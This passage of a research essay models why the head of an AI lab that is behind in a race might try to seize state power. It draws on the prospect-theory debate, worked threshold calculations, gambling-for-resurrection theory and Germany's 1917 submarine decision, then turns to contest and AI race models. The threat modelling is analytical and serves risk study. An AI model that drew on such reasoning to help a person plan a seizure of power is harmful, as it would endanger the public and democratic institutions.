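Researchers also disagree about what the fourfold pattern means. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) argued that much of it comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 each and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes, in this example a certain $2.50.

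A mirror involves no risk, so someone who understands it should value it at the average of its boxes. Yet participants overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, much as they did with the lotteries. Those who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average. Oprea concluded that the lottery valuations were largely mistakes of the same kind and revealed little about how much people like or dislike risk.

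In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

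Confused people can give answers that look like the fourfold pattern. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will usually overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50.

Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rates fell sharply as they worked through them. He also showed that the result depended on using the median. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of a mirror was still wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, as were about three quarters of the individual valuation errors. The findings are compatible because the typical careful participant valued mirrors correctly, while those who didn't tended to err in the predicted direction. But the typical careful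 participant still showed the pattern with lotteries, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

The economist Peter Wakker thinks much of the argument is misplaced. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the pattern was rational or confined to risk. Complexity would then be one cause of probability weighting, and finding a cause does not make the behaviour disappear. Oprea also says, in his *Reply to Data Colada*, that he was not proposing to replace prospect theory with complexity.

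The results also depend on how people are asked. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, found the pattern when people put prices on gambles. But when people chose between a gamble and its expected value in cash, their choices were indistinguishable from random ones. This finding is more awkward for premise 3, because a lab head deciding whether to seize power is making a choice rather than pricing a gamble.

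A newer experiment by George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, gave more support to prospect theory. Data Colada reports that participants who chose directly between a gamble and a sure sum took more risk when the gain was unlikely than when it was likely. But only about half of them took the gamble with a 10% chance of winning. So in a direct choice, a long shot may appeal to people more than other gambles do, without appealing to most of them.

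Complexity could also put people off a gamble. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) models a person who works out a gamble's expected utility and then subtracts a penalty for how complicated its probabilities are. In one version, the penalty depends only on the number of different possible outcomes. A seizure could end in many ways, including full control, partial control, exile, prison or death, so such a person would find it less attractive than its expected utility alone implies. The penalty is also the same for gains and losses, so a front-runner and a losing lab head who faced the same set of probabilities would subtract the same amount. The paper is theoretical and does not measure the size of the penalty.

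If overweighting small chances is mostly a mistake, help with the calculation should reduce it. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Oprea and Vieider in which people who already knew the odds also saw sample outcomes from each gamble, and their insensitivity to probability disappeared. A lab head has the staff and computing power to simulate a business decision thousands of times. A plot to seize power would be far harder to simulate, and the need for secrecy would exclude most of the people who might notice that the lab head was giving a 5% chance too much weight.

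## One seizure valued by a front-runner and by a losing lab head

Suppose a front-runner and a losing lab head would each have a 5% chance of success if they tried to seize power. Both value winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and a failed seizure at −50. They value a successful seizure at 100 + G, where G is how much more ruling is worth to them than winning the race. Each has a threshold, the smallest G that makes an attempt attractive, and the lower it is, the more tempted they are.

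The numbers are hypothetical and the units are arbitrary, so multiplying every value by ten would multiply the thresholds by ten without changing anyone's choice. The values should be read relative to the difference between winning and losing, which is 100. If G is 500, ruling beats winning by five times as much as winning beats losing. G is measured after subtracting inhibition, the lab head's dislike of what a seizure would involve.

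If neither attempts a seizure, the front-runner will certainly win and the losing lab head will certainly lose. Both treat winning as their reference point, the front-runner because they expect to win and the losing lab head because they have not accepted defeat.

### The part that is opportunity cost

A 5% chance of success means 19 failures for every success. A risk-neutral person therefore attempts a seizure only if they would gain more than 19 times as much from success as they would lose from failure.

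Failure would take the front-runner from 100 to −50, a loss of 150, so G has to be above 19 × 150 = 2,850. The losing lab head would fall from 0 to −50, a loss of only 50. Success would gain the lab head 100 + G, which has to be above 19 × 50 = 950, so G has to be above 850.

This gap of 2,000 comes from *opportunity cost*, the value of what a person gives up by choosing one course over another, and psychology plays no part in it. Only the front-runner has to stake first place on the attempt, because the losing lab head doesn't hold it.

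### What prospect theory adds

Now suppose that both lab heads judge the gamble as the typical student did in the 1992 experiment. The 5% chance of success has a weight of 0.132, and the 95% chance of failure has a weight of 0.850. The weights don't add up to 1 because Tversky and Kahneman weight gains and losses separately. Measured from first place, success is a gain of G and failure is a loss of 150, so an attempt has a value of

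0.132 × G^0.88 − 0.850 × 2.25 × 150^0.88.

The second term is 157.2. Doing nothing has a value of zero for the front-runner, so the first term has to be above 157.2, which requires a G of about 3,140. (The thresholds here use unrounded weights.)

If the losing lab head does nothing, they are certain to lose 100, which has a value of −129.5. They therefore expect to suffer most of the pain of failing anyway, so the first term only has to cover the difference between 157.2 and 129.5. A G of about 437 is enough.

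Adding the parts of prospect theory one at a time shows what each contributes:

| Calculation | Front-runner needs G above | Losing lab head needs G above | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2,850 | 850 | 3.4 |
| With probability weighting | 970 | 210 | 4.6 |
| With loss aversion as well | 2,180 | 470 | 4.6 |
| With the curved value function as well | 3,140 | 437 | 7.2 |

Probability weighting makes a long shot much more attractive to both. Loss aversion then more than doubles the prize each needs to justify the gamble, leaving the ratio between the two prizes unchanged. The curvature of the value function raises the prize the front-runner needs, because each further unit of a huge prize adds less value. It slightly lowers the prize the losing lab head needs, because going from a loss of 100 to a loss of 150 hurts less than losing the first 100. The three effects nearly cancel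 out for the front-runner, who needs a prize close to the one expected value requires. The losing lab head needs a prize about half as large as expected value requires.

Adding the psychological effects more than doubles the ratio, but it widens the gap from 2,000 units to about 2,700, so roughly three quarters of the final gap exists without them.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Case | Front-runner, expected value | Losing lab head, expected value | Front-runner, prospect theory | Losing lab head, prospect theory |
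|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,850 | 850 | 3,140 | 437 |
| Losing lab head accepts second place | 2,850 | 850 | 3,140 | 946 |
| Failure is worth −400 | 9,500 | 7,500 | 10,460 | 7,140 |
| Losing lab head's chance is 1% | 2,850 | 4,850 | 3,140 | 2,050 |
| Front-runner's chance is 30% | 350 | 850 | 760 | 437 |

**Accepting second place.** A losing lab head who has come to terms with second place measures from 0, so doing nothing no longer feels like a loss. Their threshold rises from 437 to 946, a little above what expected value requires. They now judge the gamble as the front-runner does. Anyone who measures from what they will have if they do nothing needs the gain from success to be about 21 times the loss from failure, compared with 19 times for a risk-neutral person.

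The fall from the front-runner's 3,140 to 946 comes from opportunity cost, and the further fall to 437 comes from the losing lab head's refusal to accept the loss. If that refusal fades within months, so does the second fall, but the first lasts as long as the lab is behind.

A front-runner's reference point can move too. One who never expected to lead may still compare outcomes with losing, and so see first place as a gain. That lowers their threshold from 3,140 to about 2,150, which fits the extra risks that lucky game-show contestants took. The lower threshold is still nearly five times that of a losing lab head who has not accepted defeat.

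A value of −50 makes a failed seizure only moderately worse than losing the race, which is hard to believe if failure means prison or death. At −400, the thresholds are about 10,460 and 7,140. Both lab heads now need an enormous prize, and being behind makes much less difference proportionally. The ratio between the thresholds falls from 7.2 to 1.5, although the gap grows from about 2,700 units to 3,320.

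With failure at −500, prospect theory lowers the losing lab head's threshold to only 5% below what expected value requires, compared with about half in the starting case, because the loss of 100 that they will suffer anyway is small next to a loss of 500. If failure is worse than about −700, prospect theory makes even a losing lab head who has not accepted defeat more cautious than expected value does. Anyone who uses the psychology of losses to predict a desperate seizure therefore has to assume that the lab head sees failure as not much worse than defeat.

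A lab that is behind would presumably have weaker AI to attempt a seizure with, so its head would be less likely to succeed. If the losing lab head's chance is 1% and the front-runner's is still 5%, G must be 4,850 to justify an attempt by expected value for the losing lab head, but 2,850 for the front-runner. The losing lab head loses a third as much as the front-runner if the attempt fails, so by expected value they are more tempted than the front-runner only if their chance of success is more than a third of the front-runner's.

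Under prospect theory, the losing lab head's threshold is about 2,050 at a 1% chance, still below the front-runner's 3,140. But the formula is unreliable for chances below 5%, and no prize would tempt someone who treated a 1% chance as zero.

The last row of the table avoids chances that small, giving the front-runner a 30% chance and the losing lab head 5%. By expected value, the front-runner is more tempted, needing a G of 350 while the losing lab head needs 850. By prospect theory, the losing lab head is more tempted, needing 437 while the front-runner needs about 760. Here prospect theory changes which of the two is more likely to make an attempt, so it matters whether lab heads really choose as the theory describes.

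### Seizing power only to get first place back

So far, success has meant an outcome better than winning the race. A losing lab head might want only to be first again, in which case G is 0. A secure front-runner would gain nothing from such an attempt, so they would decline it at any odds.

At a 5% chance of success, the losing lab head also declines, because the attempt has a value of −157.2 and accepting defeat has a value of −129.5. They need a chance of about 17% before an attempt is worthwhile under prospect theory, compared with 33% under expected value.

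This halving is one of the more robust results in the example. Every outcome is now either a loss or the reference point, so loss aversion cancels out, and the result doesn't depend on a guess about how good it would be to rule a country. The result also applies to a front-runner whom the government is about to push aside, like the CEOs in the scenarios by Forethought and the AI Futures Project, if being pushed aside is as bad as losing the race. That person faces the same certain loss and probably has a better chance of preventing it. Even so, a 17% chance of success would be hard for a company trying to overthrow a state to reach.

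### Parameters from small gambles

The 1992 figures come from small, hypothetical gambles. Using later estimates changes the front-runner's threshold a great deal and the losing lab head's less.

The averages in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues imply a more sharply curved value function, with an exponent of about 0.7 instead of 0.88. Combined with the average loss aversion of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found, they give thresholds of about 6,980 for the front-runner and 435 for the losing lab head. The front-runner's threshold more than doubles, while the losing lab head's hardly changes, because the sharper curve makes a huge prize less attractive but also makes failure feel less different from defeat. The break-even chance for someone who only wants first place back also stays about the same, at 16%.

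Lower loss aversion reduces both thresholds in the same proportion. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports that people were loss averse at both small and large stakes, but with a coefficient of only 1.25 to 1.45. With the other 1992 figures unchanged, the front-runner's threshold is then between 1,610 and 1,910, and the losing lab head's is between 224 and 265.

Averages are also a poor guide to any one person. Imai and colleagues found that differences in how researchers ran their studies explained only about half of the variation in curvature between studies, and about a fifth of the variation in probability weighting.

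Larger stakes raise a different difficulty, because people seem to give a small chance less weight when the prize is large. Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010), in *Rationality on the rise*, had 153 people in Beijing value lotteries for real money. The small prizes ranged from 4 to 55 yuan and the large ones from 65 to 950, and participants had about 700 yuan a month to spend. They were more cautious about the large gains because they weighted the probabilities differently, while the curve of the value function stayed about the same. A 5% chance of the better prize had an estimated weight of about 34% when the prizes were small and 25% when they were large.

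If the weight of 0.132 in the example shrank in the same proportion, the thresholds would rise to about 4,510 and 630. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *Incentive Effects on Risk Attitude in Small Probability Prospects*, gave different people different stakes, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They also found much less risk seeking for small chances when the stakes were high. A month's spending money is a far smaller stake than control of a state, and nobody knows whether the weight would keep falling as the stakes rose to that level.

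Fehr-Duda and colleagues found no consistent effect of larger stakes for losses, but they had given participants money to cover whatever they might lose, so this result is weak evidence about a loss of liberty.

They also found that about 27% of participants chose almost exactly as someone maximizing expected value would, whether the stakes were low or high. For a lab head who chose this way, the thresholds are 2,850 and 850. Losing would still make an attempt more attractive, but only because the opportunity cost would be lower.

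### How much ruling is worth

No experiment measures G. The power formula also makes the question look easier than it is, because the value of a gain keeps growing with its size, so some G is always large enough. *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Rieger and Wang, 2006) shows that, with the 1992 parameters, a gamble with a finite average payoff can have infinite subjective value, because the extra weight on ever rarer prizes more than offsets the flattening of the value curve. This cannot happen with only two outcomes, as here, but it is a reason to distrust the formula for very large prizes. Rieger and Wang showed that a value function with an upper limit avoids the problem.

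People may well have such a limit. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that an agent with easily satisfied wants, or one that cares only about the near future, need not want to control everything. It makes this point about AI systems, but the same holds for a founder who mainly wants to be rich and admired. Someone who wants to decide how the whole future goes is much harder to satisfy.

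Expressing the thresholds in terms of how good success would feel avoids any assumption about the value function for large gains. With the 1992 figures and a 5% chance of success, the front-runner attempts a seizure only if success would feel more than 9 times as good as losing the race would feel bad. For the losing lab head who has not accepted defeat, the threshold is only 1.6 times. With the later averages, the two thresholds are 10 and 1.4. If ruling could never feel more than five times as good as losing feels bad, the front-runner would not attempt a seizure at these odds for any prize, but the losing lab head still might.

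## Gambling for resurrection

Losing the race makes a seizure more attractive by lowering S, the value of not attempting one. *Gambling for resurrection* is the extreme case, in which S falls almost as low as F, the value of trying and failing. The leader takes a risky course because only a very good result will save their position and a worse failure would leave them little worse off. If S equals F, the break-even probability is zero, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile to the leader. This is true even if the leader judges the odds accurately and does not weigh losses differently from gains.

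### From insolvent banks to losing wars

The idea comes from banking. Suppose a bank has assets worth $95 million but owes its depositors $100 million. If it closes today, its owners get nothing. They could instead make an investment with a 30% chance of gaining $35 million and a 70% chance of losing $35 million, which loses $14 million on average. If it pays off, the owners repay the depositors and keep $30 million. If it fails, the owners still get nothing, and the depositors or their insurer bear the extra loss. The owners therefore gain $9 million on average from an investment that loses money overall.

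If the bank's assets were worth $120 million, the same owners would refuse. Their stake would be worth $20 million if they did nothing and $16.5 million on average if they invested. (*Companies and banks in trouble* looks at whether real banks behave this way.)

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. They treat it as a *principal-agent problem*, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal who knows less. The agent is a head of state, and the principal is the constituency that can remove them. The constituency cannot tell whether going to war was wise given what the leader knew at the time, so it must judge by how the war turns out.

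The threat of removal for losing a war discourages leaders from starting reckless ones, but it has two drawbacks. Some leaders lose office even though they made the best decision available. Others continue a losing war that a well-informed public would end, because they would lose office if they ended it. Downs and Rocke call this second effect paradoxical, since the threat that deters leaders from starting a foolish war also gives them a reason to prolong one.

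The bankers and the losing head of state have three things in common. They must reach some threshold to survive. Their losses have a floor, so missing the threshold by a lot leaves them about as badly off as just missing it. And they can make the outcome more variable, for example with a speculative loan or a new offensive. A modest improvement that falls short of the threshold doesn't save them, so they have more reason to stake everything on a large one. The floor means they have little more to fear from the worst results than from a narrow miss.

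### A leader who cares only about staying in office

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models such a leader. The outcome x of a dispute between two countries ranges from 0, the worst for the leader, to 1, the best. The leader stays in office with the support of at least half of the *selectorate*, a group of n people. Each member supports the leader with probability x, so an outcome of 0.4 means a 40% chance of support from each.

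Goemans and Fey assume that the leader values staying in office at 1 and removal at 0, and cares about nothing else. The value of an outcome is then simply the chance of surviving it, which they approximate as

u(x) = Φ[√n (x − 1/2)].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below a given number.

This function is S-shaped. Well below an outcome of 0.5, removal is nearly certain and a small improvement hardly helps. Close to 0.5, a small improvement can decide whether the leader stays. Well above 0.5, the leader is already safe, so further success adds little. The curve is therefore convex below 0.5, where the leader seeks risk, and concave above it, where the leader avoids risk.

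In this model, a gamble widens the range of possible outcomes for the country without changing their average. Suppose the selectorate has 200 members and the leader expects an outcome of 0.4. Then √200 × (0.4 − 0.5) is −1.41, and the leader's chance of survival is 8%. If the leader takes an even gamble between 0.3 and 0.5, an outcome of 0.3 means almost certain removal and 0.5 gives a 50% chance of survival, so the overall chance rises to 25%. At an expected outcome of 0.6, an even gamble between 0.5 and 0.7 lowers the chance of survival from 92% to 75%.

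| Expected outcome | Survival with no gamble | Survival with an even gamble of 0.1 either way | Survival with the best possible gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 4% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 25% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

These figures slightly understate the effect because the approximation makes the curve too flat. An exact calculation for the leader at 0.4 gives a chance of survival below 1% without the even gamble and about 26% with it.

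The last column comes from Goemans and Fey's method for finding the gamble that maximises the chance of survival. For the leader at 0.4, that gamble gives a 65% chance of an outcome of 0.61, comfortably above the threshold, and a 35% chance of 0, which is total defeat. Total defeat is no worse for this leader than a narrow defeat, so the leader accepts a large risk of it to make the good outcome more likely.

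A leader who needs to clear a threshold will choose the gamble most likely to clear it, and will take a long shot only when nothing better is available. In the model, the best gamble has a success rate as low as 5% only if the expected outcome is about 0.03, which is already close to total defeat. A leader who is losing less badly has gambles with better odds.

Unlike in Downs and Rocke's account, everyone in this model has full information. The selectorate knows what the leader is doing and why. It would be better off if it could credibly promise to spare leaders who start from a weak position, because they would then have no reason to gamble. But after a bad outcome, the selectorate has no reason to keep that promise, and the leader knows this.

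The stronger country could prevent the gamble by offering the weaker leader a peace they could survive. Whether it does depends on how much each leader needs to stay in office. Suppose the stronger leader needs half of whatever is in dispute. If the weaker leader needs two-thirds, no division saves both, and the stronger leader prefers to let the other gamble. If the weaker leader needs only 40%, they can settle. Goemans and Fey prove a general version of this result for large selectorates, though in their model only one side can make an offer.

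### Germany's decision of 9 January 1917

Goemans and Fey illustrate the model with Germany's decision in the First World War to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sank merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning.

Germany's rulers had refused to share power with a growing working-class movement. They planned instead to reward the population for its sacrifices with the proceeds of victory, including land for settlers and payments from defeated countries that would keep taxes down. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned that an "insufficient peace" without such gains would bring down the monarchy, which gave the rulers a threshold that any peace terms had to meet. British leaders could reward their own population by extending the vote, as they did in 1918, so their hold on office depended less on the terms of peace.

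By the end of 1916, German leaders expected to fall short of victory. Erich Ludendorff, who directed the army with Paul von Hindenburg, wrote in his memoirs that in a long war "our defeat seemed inevitable". On 19 December the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded complete restitution and full reparation. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse and might turn to its submarines, but they expected to win eventually and did not offer better terms.

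The submarines might cut off enough of Britain's shipping to force it to negotiate, but they would also probably bring the United States into the war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the plan as an all-or-nothing bet. When he asked what would happen to Germany if the admirals were wrong, they asked what he expected to happen by autumn if Germany had not made full use of the submarines and had to beg for peace. People reason this way when they believe they will lose everything anyway. On 8 January 1917 Hindenburg wrote that the commanders were counting on war with America. The Kaiser and his advisers approved the campaign the next day, and it began on 1 February. President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on 2 April. Germany lost, and the monarchy fell in November 1918.

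Bethmann Hollweg had his own threshold, which was staying in office. Hans Peter Hanssen, a member of the German parliament, wrote in his diary in December that the chancellor would soon lose office unless he gave way to the generals. Bethmann Hollweg might have stopped the gamble, but he could keep his job, at least for a while, by dropping his objections. Senior staff at an AI company could face the same choice if their chief executive proposed something reckless.

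Goemans and Fey argue against two other explanations. Germany might have wanted to show its resolve, but it had already begun such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little from a third. Or its leaders might have wanted a bigger victory because they did not trust their enemies to keep a peace agreement. But at the end of 1916 they were willing to restore Belgium under certain conditions, even though this would have made Germany harder to defend, and their new demands were mostly economic.

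The case is good evidence that leaders can knowingly take a gamble that might make defeat much worse, but weaker evidence that they did so to keep their positions. Several German leaders also feared for their country's future as a great power, and we cannot tell from the historical record what they would have done if their own positions had been safe. Prospect theory also fits the case, since rulers who had promised themselves a victory would see any compromise as a loss. Goemans and Fey chose the case partly because the decision was so important, and they acknowledge that one example cannot replace a test on many wars.

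They also suggest that Germany took a series of gambles, each riskier than the last, from encouraging revolution in Russia and attacking at Verdun to the submarine campaign and the 1918 offensives. A leader who survives one failed gamble but is still below the threshold has the same reason to try another.

### Which leaders fight on

In Goemans and Fey's model, every way of losing office is equally bad. In Goemans's earlier, broader theory of when leaders end wars, what happens to them afterwards matters a great deal. As he explained in *Fighting for Survival* (2000), a leader who loses a war may stay in power, lose power, or lose power and also face exile, prison or death. He compares these fates in democracies, dictatorships and *mixed regimes*, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it, as in Imperial Germany.

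Only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to be removed and punished further whether they lose a war moderately or disastrously, so they gain little by accepting a moderate defeat and prefer to fight on. Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, expects democratic leaders and dictators to settle sooner. Democratic leaders withdraw from losing wars to appease the public, and dictators withdraw to avoid giving their internal enemies a chance to overthrow them.

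The break-even rule shows why the punishment for a moderate defeat matters. Suppose that staying in power is worth 100, losing it quietly is worth 0, and losing it and going to prison is worth −100. Fighting on leads either to victory or to disaster and prison. A leader who would keep power after a moderate defeat has no reason to fight on at any odds. One who would lose power quietly needs at least a 50% chance of victory to make fighting on worthwhile. One who would go to prison even after a moderate defeat will fight on if there is any chance of victory.

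Harsh punishment can therefore either prevent a gamble or provoke one. If it follows only a failed gamble, it lowers F and makes the leader more cautious. If it also follows an ordinary defeat, it lowers S by the same amount, so the leader has nothing left to protect by stopping.

Goemans found statistical support for the theory. As it predicts, wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides. But we cannot tell from the length of a war why its leaders continued it. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow wrote in a review of the book that one could question its overall thesis but had to take it seriously.

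Evidence from civil wars is closer to the mechanism. Prorok compared rebel and government leaders who were responsible for the war with those who were not, using a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Leaders responsible for the war were less likely to end the fighting or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to end in extreme outcomes. They were also more likely to be punished after doing badly. If the same holds in business, a founder who chose the strategy that put a lab behind has more reason to gamble than a successor who inherited it.

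Leaders may also have ways of avoiding punishment without fighting on. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when leaders replaced their foreign ministers. They argue that a new minister lets a leader concede defeat without taking all the blame, but they did not test whether these leaders were punished less. A lab head could try something similar by dismissing the chief scientist.

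Weisiger (2013) raises a more fundamental challenge in *Logics of War*, arguing that wars driven by a leader's domestic interests tend to stay limited in length or intensity. As losses mount, people learn that more fighting does not serve them, and they replace the leader or stop obeying orders. About 10% of wars between states over the past two centuries were both long and intense, and these caused 86% of battle deaths. Weisiger attributes the worst wars mainly to *commitment problems*, which arise when one side cannot trust the other to keep an agreement. For example, a declining country may fight because it expects a rising rival to impose painful terms later and cannot trust the rival's promise not to. He also cites Bennett and Stam's finding that domestic politics had a secondary but still important influence on how long wars last.

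In an AI race, these theories suggest different reasons why the head of an overtaken lab might gamble. They might want to keep their job, or they might expect the new leader's AI to become so powerful that they could put little trust in any promise of restraint. The difference matters because a secure job would remove only the first motive. Hadshar's concern that people will try to seize power before someone else does is closer to the second.

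### The same curve with a different cause

Goemans and Fey's curve looks much like the value function in prospect theory, but the value function changes shape at the reference point, while their curve changes shape at the result the leader needs to stay in office. A person who moved from an insecure job to a secure one would still have the value function but would no longer have Goemans and Fey's curve.

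This gives the two theories different predictions about what would stop a losing lab head from gambling:

| Change | Prospect theory | Gambling for resurrection |
|---|---|---|
| The board guarantees the lab head's job while the company stays behind | The urge to gamble lasts as long as second place feels like a loss | The reason to gamble disappears |
| The lab head comes to accept second place | The urge fades | The reason remains if dismissal is still likely |
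| An outsider takes over and must meet the same target | The newcomer has lost nothing and is more cautious | The newcomer has the same reason to gamble |
| Advisers correct an exaggerated sense of the odds | A long shot becomes less attractive | A lab head with nothing more to lose still takes it |

The threshold is also easier to observe than a reference point. It can appear in a loan agreement or other contract, or in a forecast of when the money will run out. Some thresholds are vaguer, such as the limit of a board's patience, and a lab head may not know exactly what result would save them.

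When its conditions hold, gambling for resurrection can also have a much larger effect than the curvature of the value function. In the earlier example of a sure $50 loss, curvature lowered the chance of success a person needed to take the gamble only from 50% to about 46%. For a leader who will lose their position anyway and cannot lose anything more, the required chance falls to zero.

But thresholds cannot explain all of this gambling, because contestants on *Deal or No Deal* had no job to lose and the unlucky ones still turned down good offers. Both effects can also act on the same person. A founder about to lose control of a company may have sound reasons to gamble and also be unable to accept the loss, in which case guaranteeing their job would remove only part of the temptation.

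### Whether the conditions hold for a lab head

The head of an AI lab can face such a threshold, because boards can dismiss chief executives and a company that needs outside money to train its next model depends on investors who may back a rival instead. Like the constituency in Downs and Rocke's model, a board knows less than the person it supervises and may have to judge by results. A founder who controls most of the votes is safer from dismissal but can still run out of money.

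The head of the second or third AI company may still meet the threshold, and keep their job without gambling, if customers and investors will support several companies. In Goemans and Fey's terms, the labs' requirements then add up to less than the whole prize, and a merger or a division of the market could satisfy everyone. The requirements are much more likely to exceed the prize if investors believe that the winner will take everything.

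The head of a lab can also lose only so much in most business failures. If an expensive training run goes wrong, they may lose their job and much of their fortune, but they remain free and can start another company. If the board was going to dismiss them anyway, even a small chance of success can make the run worth trying. A failed attempt to seize power could bring prison or death, so it lacks the limit on losses that makes a lawful gamble attractive.

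Suppose a lab head values keeping control of the company at 100, dismissal at 0 and a failed seizure at −400. The break-even probabilities below cover a seizure that would only save the lab head's position and one that would bring a prize worth ten times as much. They also cover different outcomes if the lab head does nothing, and assume that prison is equally bad whatever the crime.

| What the lab head faces without a seizure | S | Break-even if success is worth 100 | Break-even if success is worth 1,000 |
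|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 0 | 80% | 29% |
| A 75% chance of prison | −300 | 20% | 7% |
| Certain prison | −400 | Any chance | Any chance |

A lab head who faces only dismissal needs very good odds or an enormous prize to justify trying to seize power. The prospect of prison changes the calculation far more than losing the race does, because someone who already expects prison has much less to lose if the attempt fails. A lab head might be in that position if the company's collapse would expose a fraud they had hidden. Even then, fraud would probably be punished less severely than trying to overthrow a government, so the last row is an extreme case.

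A seizure already under way could create the same problem. Once a lab head has taken illegal steps towards a seizure, stopping no longer returns them to where they started, because someone may still discover what they did. Their S falls as the evidence accumulates, and going through with the plan can begin to look safer than abandoning it. Gambling for resurrection may therefore better explain why someone would complete a plot than why they would start one.

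The head of a lab can be hiding a crime or be halfway through a plot even when the lab isn't losing, although losing makes a fraud more likely to come to light. The head of a leading lab who is under criminal investigation could be more desperate than the head of a trailing lab who expects to be dismissed with a generous payment.

The remaining condition is a way to make the outcome more variable. It is the easiest to meet because a lab head has many lawful ways to take risks, such as pursuing an unproven research direction, releasing a model early or merging with another lab. These alternatives also make a seizure less attractive. A lab head who cares only about keeping their position should choose the gamble most likely to save it, so they should prefer a lawful gamble with a 10% chance of success to a seizure with a 5% chance, even before counting the risk of prison.

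A lab head might consider seizing power after the lawful gambles have failed, or if they want something that no lawful gamble could provide. Germany's successive gambles are a reason to take the first possibility seriously. But a company that has lost several large bets has probably also lost much of the money, staff and trust that a seizure would require.

A board could weaken the incentive to gamble by offering an unsuccessful lab head a comfortable exit, with a payment and perhaps a continuing role. The board can write this promise into a contract, which the selectorate in Goemans and Fey's model cannot do. But an executive who does not fear dismissal has less reason to avoid reckless business decisions in the first place, which is the drawback Downs and Rocke identified.

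Some leaders keep fighting even when they could go into exile. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric contrasts two dictators whose enemies were closing in on their capitals. Idi Amin fled Uganda in 1979 and eventually settled comfortably in Saudi Arabia. Muammar Gaddafi had offers of sanctuary from several countries in 2011 but stayed in Libya and fought until he died.

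## Risk-taking by people who are behind in a contest

A competitor who is behind also has a threshold to pass, set by a rival's performance. If only the winner gets a prize, losing narrowly is worth no more than losing badly, so the trailing competitor has the same reason to gamble as a political leader about to lose office. This is easier to test than theories about heads of state, because researchers can run contests in a laboratory and study thousands of sporting contests with clear rules.

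### Why the player behind wants variance

Suppose two companies will each launch one product, and customers will buy only the better one. The leader's product will score 10 for quality and the follower's will score 8, so the follower is certain to lose. The follower could switch to an unproven design with a 20% chance of scoring 12 and an 80% chance of scoring 3. Its average score would fall from 8 to 4.8, but its chance of winning would rise from zero to 20%. If the leader made the same switch instead, its chance of winning would fall from 100% to 20%.

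When second place is worthless, the follower benefits from *variance*, which measures how widely results spread around their average. If instead winning earns $100 million and a product that scores 8 still earns $40 million in second place, the unproven design earns only $20 million on average, so the follower should keep the safe one.

Economists have found the same pattern in races that last many rounds. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) studies two players who can change how much the gap between them varies, but not its average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. An earlier version of the paper, *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*,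 gives a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead. A company with a narrow lead may therefore gamble as readily as the one behind it.

Taking risks helps a follower catch up only if its luck differs from the leader's. Two companies that pursue the same research idea will tend to succeed or fail together, so the follower stays behind. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) showed that a laggard has a reason to choose a less promising path simply because it is different. On average, that choice widens the leader's advantage.

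Real companies can also give up. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, modelled a winner-takes-all contest in which each player pays a running cost to stay in and can quit at any time. The follower takes the risky option, however poor its average return, until the leader is so far ahead that the follower drops out. A larger prize or a lower running cost keeps the follower gambling for longer. The leader sometimes gambles too, to force out a follower who is close to quitting. This happens when the risky option is somewhat better than the safe one on average, but not by enough to justify the risk for its own sake.

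If AI labs resemble Liu's players, the head of an overtaken lab is more likely to gamble than the head of one that has trailed far behind for years, who is more likely to sell the company. Prospect theory makes the same prediction if expectations set the reference point, but for a different reason. The players in all these models judge the odds correctly and don't feel losses more keenly than gains. So if real competitors take more risk when they are behind, that alone doesn't show that prospect theory explains their behaviour.

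### Position in models of AI races

In most models of AI races, the gamble is cutting corners on safety. The best-known early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each team has some level of capability and decides how much of it to devote to safety, which slows the team down. The fastest team wins and builds the technology, which either works or causes a disaster that harms everyone. The less the winner devoted to safety, the more likely the disaster.

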